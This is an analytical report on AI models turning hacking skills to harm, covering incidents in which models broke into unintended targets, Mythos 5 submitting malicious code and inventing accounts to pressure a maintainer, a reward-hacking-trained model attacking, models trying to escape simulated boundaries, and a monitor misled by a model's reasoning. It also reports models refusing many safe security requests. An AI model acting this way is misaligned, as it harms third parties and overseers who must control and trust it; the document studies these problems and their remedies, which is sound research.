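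Later training can also turn a model's skills to harm. Anthropic researchers built a simplified simulation of the earlier attack on Hugging Face, with easy technical steps so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack. The researchers had also deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in exercises that encouraged reward hacking, and it carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

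### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access, so a configuration error can't explain what Mythos 5 did there in July 2026. The institute had not told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute's technical report, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), lists 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts, with no known harm. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project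 and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, a summary periodically replaces the model's working record, and the researchers edited this summary just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They added as many as 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

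With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked anyway when it went back to the task, and did so in every sample even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a single unambiguous line stopped the upload to PyPI. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put the line in the latest output, while Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a long summary that also contained statements suggesting the opposite. Anthropic's experiment with reminders had already shown that an instruction quickly has less effect once the model has taken a few more turns.

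Other models showed the same gap between answers and conduct. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would cause real harm. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested, so it may behave worse outside tests.

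The replays also help separate biased reasoning from recklessness. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid arguments for the maintainer being simulated but none for the maintainer being real. Random mistakes would have gone both ways, so this looks like bias. But only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. The other runs contained no stated worry about hurting someone for the model to argue away, which is closer to recklessness.

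Anthropic trained Mythos 5 and the institute ran the British test, so both have a stake in what they investigated. Both arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine transcripts and carry out its own review.

### Whether anything was co-opted

In the Claude exercises, the models had instructions to break into a computer, but they broke into the wrong one. Whether this was a new use of their hacking skill depends on whether the skill was for breaking into any system or only into systems whose owners had agreed. Training can't settle this if every target in it was a simulation or had a willing owner.

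The hedgehog is a better comparison for such cases than feathers. Buss and colleagues mention that it rolls into a ball when a predator approaches and does the same in front of a car. As with the insect that circles a street lamp, nothing has co-opted the behaviour. A model's persistence may be similar. Training rewards a model for continuing to look for a solution because most exercises have one. In three of the four Claude incidents, the model kept looking after it had failed to get the flag from its intended target or could no longer reach that target. Mythos 5 chose the PyPI route early, and Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution. It then kept working to get past the obstacles to uploading the package.

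This persistence also appears outside hacking. Anthropic gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without getting past a simulated security boundary. Mythos 5 tried to get past it in 59% of runs, the older Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70%, and Mythos 5.1 never tried.

The case for co-option is stronger for the other skills Mythos 5 used. Opening an account and writing a polite message to a colleague are everyday office tasks. In the British test, the model used such skills to invent people and put pressure on a stranger, though nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. If training had favoured these skills only for honest work, the model co-opted them to pursue its task. This is uncertain, because some of the faulty computer-use tasks had already led it to submit invented personal details, and Anthropic does not report whether those attempts earned a reward.

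The table applies the three requirements to each case. For the AI cases, the third column gives the new use, because none of these uses helped a model survive or reproduce.

| Case | Original skill | New use | Cause of the change | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage group | Writing and repairing programs | Hiding software that steals secrets | The group's operators | How much hacking training had already rewarded |
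| Opus 4.7 | Hacking in exercises | Same use, real target | The model's assumption that it had permission, and the open connection | Whether training ever rewarded checking for permission |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | Hacking, and ordinary use of websites | Spreading a malicious package to outsiders | The model's biased reading of the evidence, and the open connection | Where the bias came from, and whether the model had doubts it didn't write down |
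| Research model | Hacking in exercises | Same use, real target | The model's persistence after its target shut down, with no easy exit | How often it would eventually have stopped |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Hacking in exercises | Same use, real target | The model's persistence, and a broken exit command | What replays would show, since Anthropic has assessed this case only briefly |
| Mythos 5 in the British test | Hacking, and writing to people | Deceiving a maintainer | The model's pursuit of the flag | Whether training ever rewarded similar deception |

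The table lists only immediate causes. Later training could be an underlying cause in every row except the first, either because it rewarded persistence or because it didn't teach the model when to stop. Comparing Anthropic's two versions of Mythos 5 doesn't show how much the missing lessons mattered, because the released version also had the new penalty for asking questions. A model that has learned not to ask may be less likely to check whether it has permission. To separate the two causes, Anthropic would have to train one copy with only the penalty added and another with only the lessons removed, then test both in the same exercise.

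## Whether a skill's origin should change the remedy

Closing an internet connection can stop an attack during a test, but a developer can't rely on isolation for a model it sells, because customers want the model to work on real systems. The developer can instead remove the dangerous skill, train the model to use the skill differently, or restrict who may use it. Removing the skill makes sense only if the developer can separate it from its benign uses. Retraining makes sense if the model uses a legitimate skill at the wrong times, and restricting access makes sense if the wrong people use it.

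### Leaving the skill out of training

The most direct way to keep a model from having a skill is not to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this by filtering out training text that could help someone make a biological weapon. A program first checked each document against a list of terms such as "pathogen" and kept those containing fewer than two of the terms, which were more than 90% of the total. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, then assessed the rest and discarded those it rated as hazardous. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document containing two or more of the terms, about 8% of pretraining documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

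Each question on the usual test of hazardous biology has four possible answers, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest one scored 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which a model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of knowledge outside biology.

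The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best protections added after pretraining. One such protection, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models any more hazardous knowledge. A suppressed skill is still in the weights, so it can be recovered without being taught again, but an attacker has to teach a skill that the model never learned.

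The filtered models could still use hazardous facts supplied in the prompt. They did well when given a passage containing the answer, because they could still read scientific text. Teaching them the facts may also be cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker who already had suitable text could undo the filter for less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get than the computing, since the hazardous-knowledge tests and their documents cost more than $200,000 to make.

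Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents can remove more of a skill. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used this method to try to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest token-filtered model was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology.

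### Facts and abilities

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or willingness to help with harm. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) suggests that removing dangerous knowledge and removing toxic language may be different problems. If so, filtering out facts about hacking would not have made Mythos 5 more careful.

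Finding software flaws is a skill, not a fact or a propensity. Carlini and colleagues point out that no training document describes an undiscovered flaw. A model that finds one therefore has to work it out from the code. It can then use what it found to patch the software or attack it.

A developer could still leave text that teaches the later stages of an attack out of the training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developer excludes collections of exploits, malware source code and practical attack guides. This may make it harder for the model to turn a flaw into an attack. But a model that has learned to repair code will probably still notice when a program accepts a message without checking its length.

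Protein models give some idea of how much of a skill can survive filtering of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, those trained on the filtered data still improved about 36% as much as those trained on the full data, presumably by applying what they had learned from other proteins. The estimate is rough, with a range of 13% to 60%. The share could well be higher for hacking, because repairing code and attacking it share many steps.

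Another method is to keep the skill in a part of the network that the developer can switch off. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a model and trained each one mainly on a single risky subject. Disconnecting a module worked about as well as training a separate model on filtered data. For five combinations of subjects, the modular model needed a fifth of the computing that separate models would.

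The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, and the experiment tested how well the model predicted such papers. Ordinary code stayed in the shared part of the network. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a developer could disconnect a model's hacking skills and keep its ability to repair code. Roland and colleagues warn that heavily overlapping skills may be impossible to separate by any method.

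### Unlearning

Developers can also try to remove a skill after training, which researchers call unlearning. The simplest method adjusts the weights to increase the model's loss on chosen text, the reverse of pretraining. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) did this to a Llama model with sets of 50 Wikipedia passages. The model's accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on questions about those passages, 3.6 points on other passages about the same topic, and 2.9 points on unrelated topics, almost a third of the intended drop. Two gentler methods did much less harm, but they also made the model forget less.

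The mice bred without Syk had a similar problem, because the gene had more than one use. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) likewise attributes the failure of simple unlearning to its disrupting internal representations that harmful and benign skills share.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to protect the shared parts. The method first records the model's activity on benign requests from the risky field and finds the main directions of that activity, V. It then allows only changes whose effect on any activity h is

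ΔW · P · h, where P = I − V·Vᵀ

Here ΔW is the change in the weights, and P removes the part of h that lies along the benign directions. If h lies entirely along those directions, P·h is zero and the change has no effect.

One version of the method preserved at least 99.6% accuracy on matched benign questions. But scores on a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell only from 41.1% to 39.1% in one model and from 38.4% to 31.5% in another, where guessing would score about 25%. The formula also implies that the method could not weaken breaking in at all if breaking in used only the directions that repair uses.

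### Changing the propensity

A developer that can't separate a skill from its benign uses can still try to change when the model uses that skill. After the July 2026 incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks, then resumed most of them with a new classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape the environment. By September it had also fixed or removed many of the faulty computer-use tasks and written more exercises that teach a model when to stop.

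Mythos 5 averaged about 4 on Anthropic's scale of biased reasoning, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic did not make these improvements in response to the problem, because it had not tracked biased reasoning until it investigated the incidents. Mythos 5.1 also scored only 1.9 early in reinforcement learning, so exercises later in that stage can't explain most of its low score.

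Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also look better when compared with Mythos 5 than with older models. In the simulated exercise with no permitted solution, they did severe harm in about a third of runs, while the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did so in 21% and 22%. The older models may have done less harm because they were less skilled, and the test can't separate lack of skill from restraint.

Even a large change in propensity leaves the skill in place. Rathi and Radford note that people can easily get around a model's training to refuse, either with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, so refusal training is weakest for models that anyone can download.

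Refusal also works badly when a request could serve either repair or attack. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks based on vulnerable software. For each task, a model had to explain a flaw, write a proof of concept that demonstrated it, and write a full exploit. Three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that needed less work to become an attack. The researchers counted proofs of concept rated 3 or 4 and all exploits as risky.

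Five of the seven closed models, whose weights are not public, refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The other two helped with some risky requests and were poor at telling them from safe ones. Human experts also find the distinction hard, since pairs of raters disagreed on whether a proof of concept was risky or safe about 18% of the time.

The line does mark a real difference, however. Giving one model a finished proof of concept rated 4 raised its successful exploits from 15 to 26 out of 27. With a rating of 3, they rose from 14 to 17 out of 24. There was no such jump at the lower ratings.

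### Restricting access

A developer can instead offer the skill only to people it trusts. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it limited the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give defenders what Anthropic calls a head start. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company began adding about 150 organisations. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could benefit first if developers release them carelessly.

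Claude Fable 5 is available to ordinary customers, so it needs different safeguards. Classifiers check its inputs and outputs and block prohibited requests, such as those for malware or exploits to use in an attack. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to an Opus model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations. The skill has the same origin in both products, but Anthropic treats it differently depending on who is using the model.

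Vetting users might have kept the GTG-20006 espionage group from using Claude, but it would not have prevented the four incidents, because the testers had permission and meant no harm. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Because the instructions described an offensive exercise, the classifiers would have triggered near the start and stopped the legitimate exercise too, which is why testers run models without them.

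A less restrictive monitor has to judge what the model is doing, and the model's reasoning can mislead the monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the PyPI incident, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Access limits also achieve less when people can get a similar skill elsewhere. The three open models that Saebo and colleagues tested rarely refused, and they succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check. Defenders can end up with less help than attackers. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's staff found that leading models refused to assist with urgent defensive work, so they switched to open models they ran themselves.

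### Purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases many of a provider's duties on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applications, must assess the risks of both this use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

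Intended purpose depends on what the provider states, whereas function in the biological sense depends on what training rewarded. If a company sells a code-repair assistant, the intended purpose is repair, even if some training exercises rewarded attacks. A company that never rewarded attacks could still foresee that criminals would want them. The definition of misuse fits a criminal well, but it fits poorly when a model attacks the wrong company during an authorised test, since nobody is using the model for that.

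The Act also has a rule for something like co-option. If a company changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk, the company takes on the duties of a provider, and responsibility moves largely to it.

A general-purpose model has no single purpose to judge misuse against, so the EU AI Act classifies these models mainly by what they can do. It treats the most capable ones as posing systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must reduce systemic risks from their development or use, report serious incidents, and test the models, including with simulated attacks. The preamble mentions both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, so a provider can't avoid these duties by showing that a harm was one rather than the other.

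Under the Act, a model's abilities largely determine which duties apply, but providers must also document where the training data came from, how they filtered it, and what they designed the model to optimise for. This training history helps regulators check whether providers have met their duties.

### What the history adds

A break-in does the same damage wherever the skill behind it came from, and a developer can use some remedies without knowing that origin. For example, a classifier can block an exploit regardless of how the model learned to write it. Anthropic reduced biased reasoning with extra exercises in stopping, even though it never found a single root cause.

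Other remedies depend on knowing the skill's history. In February 2026, Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a copy saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the exercises. It could do this only because it knew roughly when the habits had begun and what had encouraged them. Similarly, removing the reward for working exploits is an option only for a developer that had such a reward, not for one that rewarded only repairs.

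A skill's history therefore seems to matter more for deciding how to train the next model than for deciding how to protect people from the current one. Researchers could test how much it matters for training by using models whose histories they control. They could reward one copy of a model for attacks that worked and another only for repairs, and train both until they broke into simulated servers equally often when asked. They would then apply the same remedies to each copy and measure how often it still broke in, how well it still repaired code, and how much fine-tuning it took to restore the attacks.

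Suppose unlearning halved the break-ins by each copy, but lowered repair skill by 2 points in the attack-trained copy and 20 points in the repair-trained copy. A developer would then need to know how a copy was trained before choosing unlearning. The developer wouldn't need to know this if every remedy had the same benefits and drawbacks for both copies.

Researchers could test remedies for propensity on a second pair of models, one rewarded in training for escaping its environment and one that never learned when to stop. On each model, they would compare removing the faulty exercises with adding lessons in when to stop, to find out whether the lessons could replace the work of tracing and removing those exercises. Anthropic has found that such lessons can reduce reward hacking and biased reasoning, which suggests that they may help both models.
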